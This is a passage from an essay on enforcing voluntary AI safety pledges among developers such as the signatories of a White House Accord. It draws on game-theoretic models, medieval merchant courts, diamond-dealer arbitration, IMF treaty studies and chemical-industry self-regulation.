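4. If the explanation is a good one, the others clarify the rule or offer help. The Montreal Protocol was the first treaty whose members promised substantial money towards developing countries' extra costs of compliance.
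5. If no good explanation remains, the others put pressure on the party's standing. It must then either comply or openly defy the rule, which even powerful states find uncomfortable. After years of American complaints, the Soviet Union admitted that the radar broke the treaty and agreed to remove it.

The AI commitments provide for little of this. If one of the Accord's six companies failed to hire an auditor, the others could ask why at their standards meetings, but that company would not have to answer.

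Chayes and Chayes also think people overestimate free riding. American presidents sent Congress long lists of alleged Soviet violations, yet the United States made no serious move to withdraw from the treaties concerned. In their view, members that still benefit will carry on despite some cheating, until it becomes widespread or a major party commits a particularly bad breach. This is less reassuring about exit than about cheating, since in Barrett's model a party leaves a large agreement precisely because it expects the others to carry on without it.

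### Escape clauses

A rigid promise can force a party under pressure to either bear the full burden or leave for good. Many trade agreements avoid this with an escape clause, which lets a country suspend some of its obligations without breaking or ending the agreement.

In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) model two countries that set trade barriers in each round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Domestic firms lobby for protection, and neither government can foresee how strong the pressure will be in later rounds. With an escape clause, a government can raise its barriers for one round, accept a penalty and then return to cooperating. The other government tolerates this because it may want to use the clause itself later.

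The earlier example of two AI developers can show why the penalty must be neither too low nor too high. Each earned 3 per round if both tested their models as promised, 5 in a round when it alone skipped the tests, and 1 per round after cooperation broke down. Suppose the discount factor is 0.8, the penalty for using the escape clause is 4, and developer A could earn 15 in one exceptional round by releasing a model untested.

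| A's choice | This round | Value of later rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Break it and leave | 15 | 4 | 19 |
| Use the escape clause | 11 | 12 | 23 |

With the clause, A pays the penalty and returns instead of leaving for good. If the penalty were more than 8, A would rather leave. If it were less than 2, A would use the clause even in ordinary rounds, when skipping the tests earns it only 2 more than doing them, and the promise would no longer keep A testing.

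The size of the windfall does not affect the upper limit on the penalty, because A collects the windfall whether it leaves or uses the clause. The less A would lose in later rounds by leaving, the lower the limit. If A could earn 2 per round after leaving instead of 1, the highest workable penalty would fall from 8 to 4. If A could earn more than 2.5, no penalty would work, because any penalty large enough to deter routine use would also drive A out. An escape clause can keep a party in the agreement through a bad period only if membership is worth enough to it in normal times.

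In Rosendorff and Milner's model, a party that uses an escape clause pays a penalty voluntarily and in public to keep its reputation. No outside body has to collect the penalty, but the institution does have to tell the other parties whether it was paid, so the escape clause depends on reporting.

Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a country that used the main escape clause had to compensate the affected exporters or face equivalent retaliation. Governments could often get similar protection on easier terms by accusing foreign firms of dumping, or selling exports at unfairly low prices. They invoked the anti-dumping clause more than 2,000 times in the three decades after 1970. This fits the prediction that parties will often use clauses that carry little penalty, although Rosendorff and Milner do not test it systematically. OpenAI's 2025 clause about rivals without comparable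 safeguards is also a kind of escape clause, but the company would face no penalty for using it except any criticism that followed.

Escape clauses can also make an agreement easier to reach. If the parties expect the terms to last a long time, each has more reason to hold out for better ones. Rosendorff and Milner argue that temporary relief from obligations lowers the stakes of the bargaining, and that many trade agreements would have been politically impossible without it.

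### Looser terms and wider membership

Parties that would refuse a strict promise may accept a looser one. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2022), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, model identical countries that can join or leave an agreement at any moment without paying anything. Members contribute to a shared good that benefits every country, such as limiting climate change. The agreement sets a weight λ, between 0 and 1, that each member must give to the other members' interests when deciding whether to contribute. A member counts the others' benefits as much as its own when λ is 1 and ignores them when λ is 0.

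Suppose, to use invented numbers, that contributing costs a country 3.5 times the benefit it gets from its own contribution, and that the countries' relationship has no end date. In an agreement with m members, each member contributes if 1 + λ(m − 1) is at least 3.5. As in Barrett's model, the stable agreement is the smallest that meets this condition. It has four members if λ is 1, six if λ is 0.5 and eleven if λ is 0.25.

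Colombo and colleagues find that looser agreements leave every country better off, but this result depends on the assumption that each country contributes either as much as it can or nothing. In their model, loosening an agreement therefore brings in more contributors without reducing what each one gives. A looser AI pledge would probably attract more developers but also require less of each.

Membership can also grow over time if the relationship has a known end date. As that date approaches, each contribution has less time to produce benefits, so more members are needed to make it worthwhile. Eventually even full membership is not enough and the agreement ends. This happens sooner under looser terms. Membership in this model grows because time is running out, not because parties learn to trust each other, so the model gives little reason to hope that developers who start with an easy pledge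 will gradually accept a harder one.

### Voluntary pledges as a trial for AI rules

Several people told Transformer in 2024 that the White House's voluntary AI commitments were a good first step because they were quicker and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules in action. Shannon Kellogg, Amazon's vice president of public policy, called the commitments "a foundation" for work with policymakers and governments around the world. Trump made a stronger claim after the Accord was signed, telling reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing".

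A prototype can be useful even if companies often fall short of it, as long as somebody learns from the failures and writes a better rule. Self-policing requires more, because companies have to find and correct lapses without waiting for a law. Chris Painter of METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer that voluntary testing would not be enough indefinitely and that outside assessments would eventually need "teeth".

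David Robinson, a former leader on OpenAI's safety team, called the Accord no substitute for law and pointed out that new generations of models now arrive only weeks apart. That pace is a reason to prefer pledges to slow legislation, but it is also a problem for the process Chayes and Chayes describe. The argument over the Krasnoyarsk radar took years. A developer could release several generations of models while its rivals were still discussing whether it had broken a pledge.

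*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) offers a more formal argument for voluntary commitments. In its model, pairs of developers race for a large prize. A developer that takes precautions gives up a small part of its payoff and moves at speed 1, while one that skips them moves at speed s but has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out its gains. Developers tend to copy the strategies that earn the most.

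Two developers that both skip precautions finish s times as fast but lose the prize with probability p. If the prize is large enough to ignore the smaller costs, both do better taking precautions when p is above 1 − 1/s, or 33 percent when s is 1.5. But a developer that skips precautions can beat a careful rival, so precautions spread by imitation only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or about 78 percent for the same s. When p is between these two values, developers tend to skip precautions even though they would earn more if both took them.

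Han and colleagues then let the developers promise each other to take precautions. A promise takes effect only if both agree. If a developer breaks its promise, its partner or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A developer that refuses to promise goes unpunished. When the risk is low, developers that refuse come to dominate, which Han and colleagues consider desirable because precautions would not be worth taking. At intermediate risks, the most successful developers promise, keep their word and punish partners that cheat. They also skip precautions when a partner refuses to promise, so refusing gives that partner no advantage.

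Developers in this model choose whether to join, but those who join and then cheat are punished, and the result depends on that punishment. If punishing a cheat slows the punisher just as much, some developers make promises and break them. The Accord gives its signatories no way to slow a company that breaks its word. The model also includes only the developers' own losses. If a disaster harmed the public too, precautions would be worthwhile at lower risks, and it would be harder to defend skipping them because a rival refused.

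### When a rule becomes expensive

A theory of compliance also has to explain why a party stays when a rule becomes burdensome. Chayes and Chayes' best answer is that parties rarely face a plain choice between obeying and leaving. They can reinterpret the rule, ask for more time or rely on the others to tolerate a lapse. The Reagan administration badly wanted its missile defence, but it tried to reinterpret the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because withdrawing would have done it more political damage at home. Rosendorff and Milner would add the option of accepting a penalty in return for a temporary suspension.

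Japan's decision on ivory in 1989 is a harder test, because Japan had a legal way out. Members of the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species had voted to ban commercial trade in ivory, but the treaty allowed any member to exempt itself. Japan, a major ivory trader, chose not to claim an exemption. The head of its environment agency said he wanted to avoid isolation.

But Japan had more than disapproval to fear. The United States had hinted at trade sanctions, and other members might have rejected Japan's offer to host their next conference. The United States had also tied progress on future arms agreements to the Krasnoyarsk radar, and Japan joined a temporary halt to whaling only after the United States threatened trade sanctions. In all three cases, review made the reluctant government's conduct harder to excuse, but the pressure worked at least partly because others could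 withhold something that government wanted.

Even Chayes and Chayes expect deliberate violations to be more likely when the circumstances that led to an agreement have changed significantly. For an AI developer, a rival's breakthrough could be such a change. If the developer dropped its safety tests to catch up, others could criticise it, withdraw their approval and exclude it from their meetings, but they would have little else to withhold.

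## The case that reports joined to private judgments can replace a court

Merchants can refuse future business to a trader who breaks a promise, and that business matters more to the trader than their approval. But they can do this only if they know who has broken a promise. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, showed how a judge with no power to seize goods or imprison anyone could supply that knowledge by ruling on disputes and recording which awards the losers had not paid. The record would contain only accusations if the judge did not rule on disputes, and a trader could ignore an unrecorded ruling and go on trading with people who had never heard of it.

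### Trade among strangers

In the model, traders meet in pairs to exchange goods. If both are honest, each earns 1. A trader that cheats an honest partner earns an amount *a*, which is more than 1, and the partner makes a loss. If both cheat, each earns 0, as if they had not traded. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one facing the two AI developers in the earlier example.

Traders can have a reason to be honest even if they never meet again, as long as everyone knows how everyone else has behaved. The next merchant a cheat meets can then punish it for what it did to the last one. Milgrom and colleagues prove that this keeps traders honest if they are patient enough. They then consider two endless lines of traders moving past each other, where each pair meets exactly once and nobody knows what a partner did before. Cheating now has no consequences, so everyone cheats in every round.

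Telling every trader about every past deal would restore honesty, but it would be very expensive. Even a cheaper system has to give traders a reason to do things that mostly benefit other people. They have to check a partner's record before trading, take the trouble to prove a complaint when they are cheated, even though the money may be gone, and turn away a known cheat even when a deal looks profitable.

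### How the judge works

Milgrom and colleagues call their judge the law merchant, after the commercial customs that medieval traders are supposed to have shared. Each round has six stages:

1. Before trading, each trader can pay Q to ask the judge whether its partner has any unpaid judgments.
2. The two trade, honestly or not.
3. A trader that paid for a query can appeal to the judge, at a cost of C.
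4. The judge investigates without error and awards J to an honest trader whose partner cheated.
5. The cheat chooses whether to pay. Paying J costs it f(J), which is at least J, because some wealth may disappear in the transfer.
6. The judge adds any unpaid award to a permanent record.

Traders deal honestly only if both have paid for the query and neither has an unpaid judgment. Otherwise both cheat, which amounts to not trading. A trader that refuses to pay an award therefore earns nothing in any later round. Other traders turn it away out of self-interest, because they expect it to cheat them. Self-interest also leads them to pay for the query, since a trader that skips it cannot appeal and its partner can safely cheat it.

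The system works if

(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ max[a − 1, f(C)],

where δ is the discount factor and "max" means the larger of the two amounts in brackets.

The right-hand side gives two lower limits on the award. Cheating earns a − 1 more than honest trade, so if paying the award costs less than that, a trader gains by cheating and then paying. The award must also be at least C, or victims will not appeal and the judge will never hear about the cheating.

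The left-hand side is the most that paying a judgment can cost a cheat before he refuses. A trader in good standing earns 1 − Q in every later round, which is worth (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) today. If paying costs more than this, the cheat will refuse and give up trading. Victims would foresee the refusal and stop appealing, so a judge who is too severe would be as ineffective as one who is too lenient.

The system can keep traders honest even in quite bad conditions. In one of Milgrom and colleagues' examples, cheating earns seven times as much as honest trade, a query costs a third of the honest profit, and half of any payment is lost in transfer. The cheat must pay 6 for the victim to receive 3, which just covers the cost of complaining. Traders still stay honest if δ is at least 0.9.

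The award gives victims a reason to complain and culprits a way back, but it does not let the judge deter larger temptations than exclusion alone would. If merchants permanently shunned every proven cheat, cheating would be unprofitable as long as a − 1 was no more than the value of future trade, which is the same limit as before. Almendares (2025), in *'The Law Merchant,' by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, draws attention to the way back, although nobody in the model needs it because nobody cheats. Real parties make mistakes and disagree about what they promised, as Chayes and Chayes stress, and a fair that permanently expelled all of them would soon have too few merchants.

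However, a private judge costs money even when there are no disputes, because every trader pays Q in every round. Milgrom and colleagues think this expense helps explain why states eventually took over from private judges. A court that can seize a debtor's property saves everyone else the trouble of checking records.

The judge must also be honest. A dishonest judge could threaten to report a false unpaid judgment unless a trader paid a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues show that traders can sensibly refuse, because anyone who pays once can expect further demands, and a judge who carries out the threat gains nothing and loses a fee. With Q at 0.1 and δ at 0.9, this protection works for any a up to 8.2, compared with 9.1 if the judge were incorruptible. They found it harder to deter bribes from debtors, who could pay the judge to hide a genuine judgment, cheat the next partner, who sees a clean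 record, and share the profit with the judge.

### When a cheat has somewhere else to go

In this model, a trader that refuses to pay never earns anything again. Milgrom and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness that the model covers only one trading centre, and point out that merchants could cheat at a small fair and then return to Champagne with their rights intact. The following extension, which is not in their paper, shows how much the model's results depend on assuming a single centre.

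Suppose a trader that leaves without paying can earn v per round elsewhere. Staying is now worth only 1 − Q − v more per round than leaving, so a cheat pays only if

f(J) ≤ (1 − Q − v)δ/(1 − δ).

The lower limits do not change. If Q is 0.1, a is 2, complaining costs little and no wealth disappears in transfers, an award must be at least 1 to deter cheating.

| δ | v | Most a cheat would pay | Can an award of 1 or more work? |
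|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 8.1 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.8 | Yes, up to 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.45 | No |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 | No |

In the last case, those who leave earn nothing, but traders care so little about the future that even losing all their business would not deter them.

In the third case, an honest member earns 0.9 per round and a leaver earns v = 0.85, so every honest trader would rather stay. But a trader that has just cheated would have to pay at least 1 to keep an advantage worth only 0.45, so it leaves. With δ at 0.9, this happens whenever v is between about 0.79 and 0.9. An agreement can therefore have full membership, with every member better off inside, and still be unable to collect an award large enough to deter cheating.

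Unlike the identical traders in the model, real members also differ in what they could earn if they left. The member with the best prospects elsewhere is the least likely to pay an award, and a judge who lowered awards to keep that member would reduce the penalty the others face for cheating.

### Starting again among strangers

A cheat may also be able to leave one partner for another who knows nothing about the past. *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara, 2008) studies a large population in which this is always possible. Partners meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and after any round either can leave and start again with a stranger. Workers who shirk and then change jobs are in roughly this position, as are borrowers who default and move to another city.

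If everyone trusted new partners immediately, a party could cheat in the first round, leave, and do the same to the next partner indefinitely, so complete trust at the start cannot last. If everyone behaves alike, partnerships can become cooperative only after an opening period in which neither side cooperates. A party that has been through this period has a reason to keep its partner, because leaving would mean going through it again with someone new.

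The earlier payoffs of 3 for mutual honesty, 5 for cheating alone and 1 for mutual cheating show how long the opening period of distrust must be. Suppose each party has a 90 percent chance of still being in business in the next round, and a newcomer replaces any party that drops out. If partners distrust each other for only one round, a party that cheats at the first opportunity and moves on can expect about 28.6 over the rest of its life, against 28.2 if it stays honest. With two rounds of distrust, it can expect 25.8 from cheating and 26.7 from staying honest, so honesty is the better choice. But the distrust lowers the parties' average earnings from 3 per round to about 2.3, even though nobody cheats a trusting partner.

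A population can do better when some parties trust new partners immediately and others wait a round and exploit them. A party that has found a good partner then has another reason to stay, because the next one might exploit it. In one of Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara's examples, about 88 percent trust from the start, and average earnings are higher than if everyone waited. Some of the trusting parties are still exploited.

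Even a crude record of cooperation helps strangers trust each other. *Voluntarily Separable Prisoner's Dilemma with Reference Letters* (Fujiwara-Greve, Okuno-Fujiwara and Suzuki, 2008) models parties who can give their partner a letter after a round in which both cooperated. A new partner can see that the letter exists but cannot check its contents. Two strangers who both hold letters can trust each other immediately, while newcomers still go through the period of distrust. Parties have to withhold letters during that period, or a cheat could sit through one round, collect a letter and use it to exploit someone else. A reporting regime that gave new members a clean certificate as soon as they joined would create the same opportunity.

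### What happened at the Champagne fairs

Milgrom and colleagues modelled their judge partly on the fairs of Champagne, the centre of European trade for much of the thirteenth century. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011) reviewed the historical evidence in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* and found no private judges there. The fair-wardens, whom Milgrom and colleagues had taken for private judges, were officials of the counts of Champagne. By the 1260s they could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Merchants could also sue in the counts' other courts, in town courts and in church courts. Foreign merchants chose among these courts, which gave each one a reason to be impartial.

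The wardens had less power over a debtor who had gone home. After about 1260 they wrote to the authorities in the debtor's town, and if several letters had no effect, they could ban that town's merchants from the fairs. In 1299–1300 they asked London to arrest a Florentine merchant over a debt of 1,600 livres. The mayor heard the merchant's account and decided that he owed nothing, so the wardens threatened to ban London's merchants. Such threats often worked slowly or not at all. In another case, the Florentine authorities replied that they were too busy to deal with the debt.

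Yet the fairs had flourished for about 80 years before the wardens began using these bans to collect ordinary debts. Edwards and Ogilvie suggest that debtors paid because the fairs offered business they could not find elsewhere, and a debtor who came back would face a court that could seize his goods. This is close to the upper limit in the model, in which a merchant pays if access to the fair is worth more than the debt. The claim that merchants managed this without a state is wrong, because public courts judged the cases and kept defaulters away.

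*Global economic governance during the middle ages* (Sgard, 2015) also finds that the fairs' authority over distant merchants depended on their market power, which they gained and then lost. Champagne came under the French crown in 1285. In 1297 royal officials arrested the Flemish merchants at one of the fairs and sold their goods. Tax revenue from five of the six fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–9. Edwards and Ogilvie blame royal policy for the fairs' decline. Whatever the cause, a merchant with an unpaid debt had much less reason to return after 1297 than before.

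Courts and reputations can also interfere with each other. *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions* (Masten and Prüfer, 2014) models merchants who can cooperate on a wider range of deals when the threat of losing business is added to a court's penalties. But the court also weakens that threat, because some merchants who would have refused to deal with a known cheat will take the risk if they can sue. Customers might likewise buy from an AI company that had broken its safety promises if the law offered compensation for any harm.

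### How diamond dealers settle disputes

The diamond trade is a better-documented example of private judgment. Bernstein (1992), in *Opting Out of the Legal System*, studied the New York Diamond Dealers Club, which then had 2,000 members and usually a waiting list. Dealers make binding agreements with a handshake and a Yiddish phrase wishing each other luck and blessing. When they join, they sign an agreement to take any dispute with another member over diamond business to the club's arbitrators. The club can fine or expel a member who goes to court instead.

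The club keeps a judgment secret as long as the loser pays promptly, much like the law merchant's record, which lists only unpaid awards. This lets a dealer who loses a case pay without damaging a reputation built over years, and the threat of disclosure discourages delay.

Expulsion is a serious threat because members handle about 80 percent of the rough diamonds entering the United States. An expelled dealer can buy stones elsewhere but will be at a disadvantage. Moving abroad does not help much, because the club belongs to a world federation of twenty diamond exchanges, each of which must enforce the others' judgments as far as local law allows. The federation therefore reduces v, the amount a defaulter could earn elsewhere.

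The club also has rules to deal with fresh starts. An applicant needs two years in the industry, and the club displays the applicant's photograph for ten days so that members can object. New members then spend two years on probation. Visiting dealers need an introduction from a member, who takes full responsibility for their debts on the premises in return for a 1 percent commission on their deals. People who trade for a company remain personally liable, so they cannot escape a debt by letting the company fail.

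The dealers still get some help from the state. A court will not hear a dispute that a member has agreed to take to arbitration, so the loser cannot start again before a public judge. But Richman (2012), in *Norms and Law*, distinguishes such private legal systems from ordinary commercial arbitration, where the winner can ask a state court to enforce the award. An industry's private system relies mainly on expelling those who defy it and cutting off their business. Richman argues that industries create these systems because they are better than courts at making people pay, and that their cheaper procedures are a secondary advantage.

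The diamond trade had other strengths that would be hard to copy. It developed among dealers from a close-knit community who traded with each other repeatedly, although Bernstein found that it was coming to rely more on technology to spread news of reputations. The trade also admitted members carefully, so some of their honesty may be a selection effect. Bernstein concludes that private rules of this kind prevail only while following them is in the members' own interest.

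### A judge for AI developers

The signatories of the White House Accord could appoint a judge and set up a record of unresolved breaches. A standards body or a government agency could keep the record, and anyone about to buy from a developer, insure it or share sensitive information with it could check whether it had ignored a ruling. The record could leave out companies that promptly put things right, as the diamond club does. Developers might accept this more readily than full disclosure, since they could keep their test results confidential. But the public could not tell a company that had never broken a promise from one that had broken ten and paid each time.

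The register would also have to track people and models, not just company names. Otherwise, a developer might release a model through a new subsidiary, or its staff might leave and found another company with no history. If buyers could not tell such a company from an honest newcomer, they would have reason to distrust both, and other people's cheating would hurt honest start-ups.

The signatories could appoint a panel of engineers and lawyers to judge complaints. The panel would need access to test logs and would have to rule before newer models made a complaint irrelevant. A thirteenth-century document describes the wardens' court at the fairs as sitting three times a day and allowing adjournments of only one day, though cases there sometimes took much longer. If the panel relied on fees from six clients, it might hesitate to rule against any of them, whereas a judge who lives on fees from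 thousands of traders can risk offending one. A fixed levy that companies could not withdraw after losing a case would reduce this problem.

It is less clear who would complain. A merchant who receives bad cloth knows it and wants compensation. If a developer skips testing a model for dangerous biological knowledge, its rivals may never find out, and the people it has endangered do not know they are in danger. Auditors and employees would probably have to bring the cases, with the signatories protecting or rewarding them for doing so. Under the Accord, auditors report to the company's own board, so their report of a breach could go no further.

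Finally, a defaulter would have to lose access to something valuable. As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose a company makes an extra $150 million by skipping three months of tests, and good standing is worth $50 million more to it per generation of models than being outside. If its discount factor is 0.8 per generation, it would pay up to 50 × 0.8/0.2 = $200 million to keep its standing. An award between $150 million and $200 million could therefore both deter the breach and get paid. If the panel awarded only $10 million, the company would probably pay at once and skip the next set of tests too. If its prospects outside improved by $20 million per generation, it would pay at most $120 million, so any award large enough to deter the breach would go unpaid.

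A seat at the standards meetings is unlikely to be worth $50 million per generation. Advanced chips and cloud computing are worth far more, and two of the signatories, Nvidia and Google, sell them. But the merchants in the model turn a defaulter away because they fear it will cheat again. A chip seller paid in advance has no such fear, so it would only lose a sale by refusing to supply the defaulter. If the signatories agreed to refuse together, they would also face more serious antitrust questions than their standards meetings raise.

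Business customers are more like the merchants. A bank that installs a poorly tested model may lose money or data if the model fails, so it has reason to check the register and buy elsewhere. It has much less reason to do so if the missing test concerned biological weapons, because a disaster would mostly harm people who were not the AI company's customers.

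## Whether disclosure changes conduct or shows who already behaves

A bank that finds a developer's clean record on such a register can't tell whether membership made the developer careful or whether it was already careful when it joined. The bank may not mind, since it gets a careful supplier either way. A government deciding whether to rely on a pledge instead of a law should care a great deal, because a pledge that only attracts careful companies does nothing about the others. Chayes and Chayes expect reporting and review to change what parties do, while Downs and colleagues suspect that most members would have acted the same way anyway.

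Members of a voluntary scheme may behave well because the developers who join are the ones who would behave well anyway. Social scientists call this a selection effect, and it can be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten careful developers each test 90 percent of their models and ten careless ones each test 30 percent. Eight careful developers and two careless ones sign a pledge that changes nobody's behaviour. The signatories then test 78 percent of their models on average and the others 42 percent, so the pledge appears to have raised testing by 36 percentage points.

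### A promise to the International Monetary Fund

Political scientists have argued about this problem most thoroughly over Article VIII of the treaty that governs the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A country that accepts the article promises not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, so an importer with a foreign bill can get the currency to pay it. Acceptance is voluntary and brings no direct reward. The Fund rarely punishes violations, but it publishes data showing which countries restrict payments. No country can formally withdraw its acceptance, though many have broken the promise. The Dominican Republic, for example, restricted payments every year from 1967 to 1997.

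Governments that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's Articles of Agreement promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, argued that this promise constrains governments because investors and traders lose confidence in those that break it. Among 133 countries, those that had accepted the article were markedly less likely to have restrictions, after controlling for economic conditions such as growth and the balance of payments. Governments also kept the promise more often when their neighbours did, and less often when they borrowed from the Fund. She took this as a sign that competition for business disciplined governments more than the Fund did.

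Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, objected that governments had changed their conduct before they signed. Among countries that eventually accepted the article, the share restricting payments fell from 70 to 31 percent over roughly the last four years before acceptance. The Fund usually waited until a country had removed most of its restrictions before urging it to accept. Some causes of acceptance are also hard to measure. A government that has come to favor free-market policies, for example, is more likely to sign and less likely to restrict payments, so a comparison that omits this change of view will attribute its effects to the treaty. Von Stein therefore modeled together whether countries sign, whether signatories restrict payments and whether non-signatories do, allowing unmeasured causes of signing to affect restrictions too.

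Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A government may even improve its conduct before signing because it is about to stake its reputation on the promise. They also found that von Stein's model could not produce reliable estimates because it included a marker for the years after signing, which predicts almost perfectly whether a country has signed. They showed that most of the gap between the two studies came from how each had accounted for the time since a country last had restrictions. When they used von Stein's method for this in Simmons's original model, the two estimates were nearly the same, at about 12 and 13 points.

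For their own estimate, Simmons and Hopkins paired 42 to 47 new signatories with non-signatories that had similar economies and had restricted payments equally often over the previous four years. They also matched countries on signs of political will, such as openness to foreign capital. However, matching can only balance measured differences. Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018) returned to modelling unmeasured causes in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, but with weaker assumptions about their distribution.

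| Study | Method | How far signing lowered the chance of restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons | Comparison that controls for economic conditions | 18 points overall, with a peak of 27 two years after a country's last restrictions and almost nothing after six |
| Von Stein | Joint model of signing and restricting | 13 points in the first year after lifting restrictions, then almost nothing |
| Simmons and Hopkins | Matched countries | 24 points in the year after signing, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4 to 43 |
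| Braumoeller and colleagues | Joint model with weaker assumptions | 6 points for countries that signed, and 10.5 for the others if they had signed; the effect lasts about a decade |

All four studies find some effect, so signing probably did change government behavior. But the effect is much smaller than a simple comparison would suggest. In von Stein's data, signatories had restrictions in 26 percent of the years observed and non-signatories in 76 percent, a gap of 50 points. The highest estimates in the table account for about half of that gap, and the lowest for roughly an eighth.

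Braumoeller and colleagues conclude that both sides were right, because the article constrained its signatories and also screened out countries that would have had to change more. Their estimates still depend on the model. Using essentially the same records, Von Stein found that the hidden causes of signing made signatories less likely to restrict payments, while Braumoeller and colleagues found the reverse. The effect may also depend on who is in office. Warren and colleagues found that shifts to the left or right in a country's government affected whether it kept commitments of this kind.

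Screening can be useful even when it does not change conduct. Von Stein suggests that investors could learn something from a country's acceptance of Article VIII because the Fund expected the country to remove its restrictions first, which a government with no interest in open payments would not have done. Signatories of the White House Accord, by contrast, did not have to show that they already had an auditor or working controls, so outsiders can learn little from a signature about which companies are careful.

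### When the dirtier companies join

A voluntary programme without an entry test may attract the worst performers, because they have the most to gain from looking respectable. This seems to have happened with Responsible Care, which the main American chemical trade association started in 1989. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands in 1984, and the public blamed the whole industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990.

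The association made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Its codes listed more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. Every year, each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside the company had to check the report. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so at the time of the first large study.

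King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so a pound of arsenic counted for as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and branch of the industry.

Companies that polluted more than similar competitors were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, as were large companies and those with well-known names. Members then improved more slowly than other companies. After 1990, non-members increased the annual rate at which they cut pollution by about 11 percentage points, while members increased theirs by only about 2. King and Lenox suspect that membership eased the pressure to do more, because members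 could tell critics, or a court, that they followed accepted practice.

The evidence that membership made companies perform worse is weaker than the evidence that it didn't improve their performance. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left during the period. Members might also have looked dirtier because they reported more carefully. The codes also cover subjects other than toxic releases, such as accident prevention, where members could have done better.

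Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt more directly with the question of who joins. They used conditions at a company's other plants that made it more likely to join but did not themselves affect pollution at the plant being studied. For example, if new rules force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less because it already has to do some of the work, but the rules do not directly reduce pollution at its plant in Louisiana. If pollution in Louisiana changes when the New Jersey rules make Dow more likely to join, membership is probably the cause. This inference fails if Dow applies what it learns in New Jersey to its other plants, a possibility they tried to rule out with statistical tests.

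The final version of the study covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. After correcting for who joined, it found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so joining set a plant back by roughly four years. The uncorrected figures in an early version had made the programme look successful, because members' toxic air pollution relative to their size fell by 11.8 percent a year and that of other companies by only 2.6 percent.

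The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, later changed the programme to require outside certification. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports nearly 1,200 member facilities under third-party audit and a 6 percent fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017. These figures cover only members, so without the same figures for other companies, they do not show whether certification caused the fall.

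### Choosing what to report

Members of Responsible Care chose their own targets. Participants in a greenhouse gas registry that the US Department of Energy set up under a 1992 law could also choose what to disclose. They could report the savings from individual projects without reporting their total emissions, so an electricity company could list a more efficient boiler at one power station and leave out a new coal plant.

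Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, compared what electricity companies told the registry with separate data on their emissions. As a group, participants reported reductions while their actual emissions rose. Nonparticipants' emissions fell. Participation had no significant effect on carbon emitted per unit of electricity. The individual reports could all have been accurate and still have misled readers about what the companies were doing.

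The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave companies less freedom in its 33/50 programme, launched in 1991. It asked them to help cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 percent by 1992 and by 50 percent by 1995, and anyone could follow the results in public data. Releases had halved by 1994, a year early. But the EPA measured progress from 1988, so the total included three years of reductions from before the programme began. Two of the chemicals also damage the ozone layer, and companies had to phase them out anyway under the rules implementing the Montreal Protocol.

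Studies that account for differences between companies that joined and those that didn't disagree about how much the 33/50 programme reduced pollution. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, found that it significantly reduced releases by chemical companies. Gamper-Rabindran (2006), in *Did the EPA's voluntary industrial toxics program reduce emissions?*, excluded the two ozone-depleting chemicals and found no reduction in several major industries. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary pollution reductions and the enforcement of environmental law*, found that participants polluted less and that regulators then inspected them less often. If they are right, the prospect of fewer inspections gave companies a reason to take part that had little to do with public opinion, and regulators could check from the data whether those companies had cut their pollution.

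### What compulsory reporting added

Nearly all of this evidence on toxic chemicals exists because Congress made companies report. Since 1987, American factories with at least ten full-time employees have had to tell the EPA how much they release of each listed toxic chemical that they handle above a set amount. The agency publishes the results as the Toxics Release Inventory. King and Lenox estimate that it covered more than 95 percent of the chemical industry's production.

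Unlike members' own reports, the inventory included companies that had refused to join Responsible Care, and it began before the programme did. Every factory also had to report pounds of the same chemicals, so no company could report a favourite project instead of its total. King and Lenox remark that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries.

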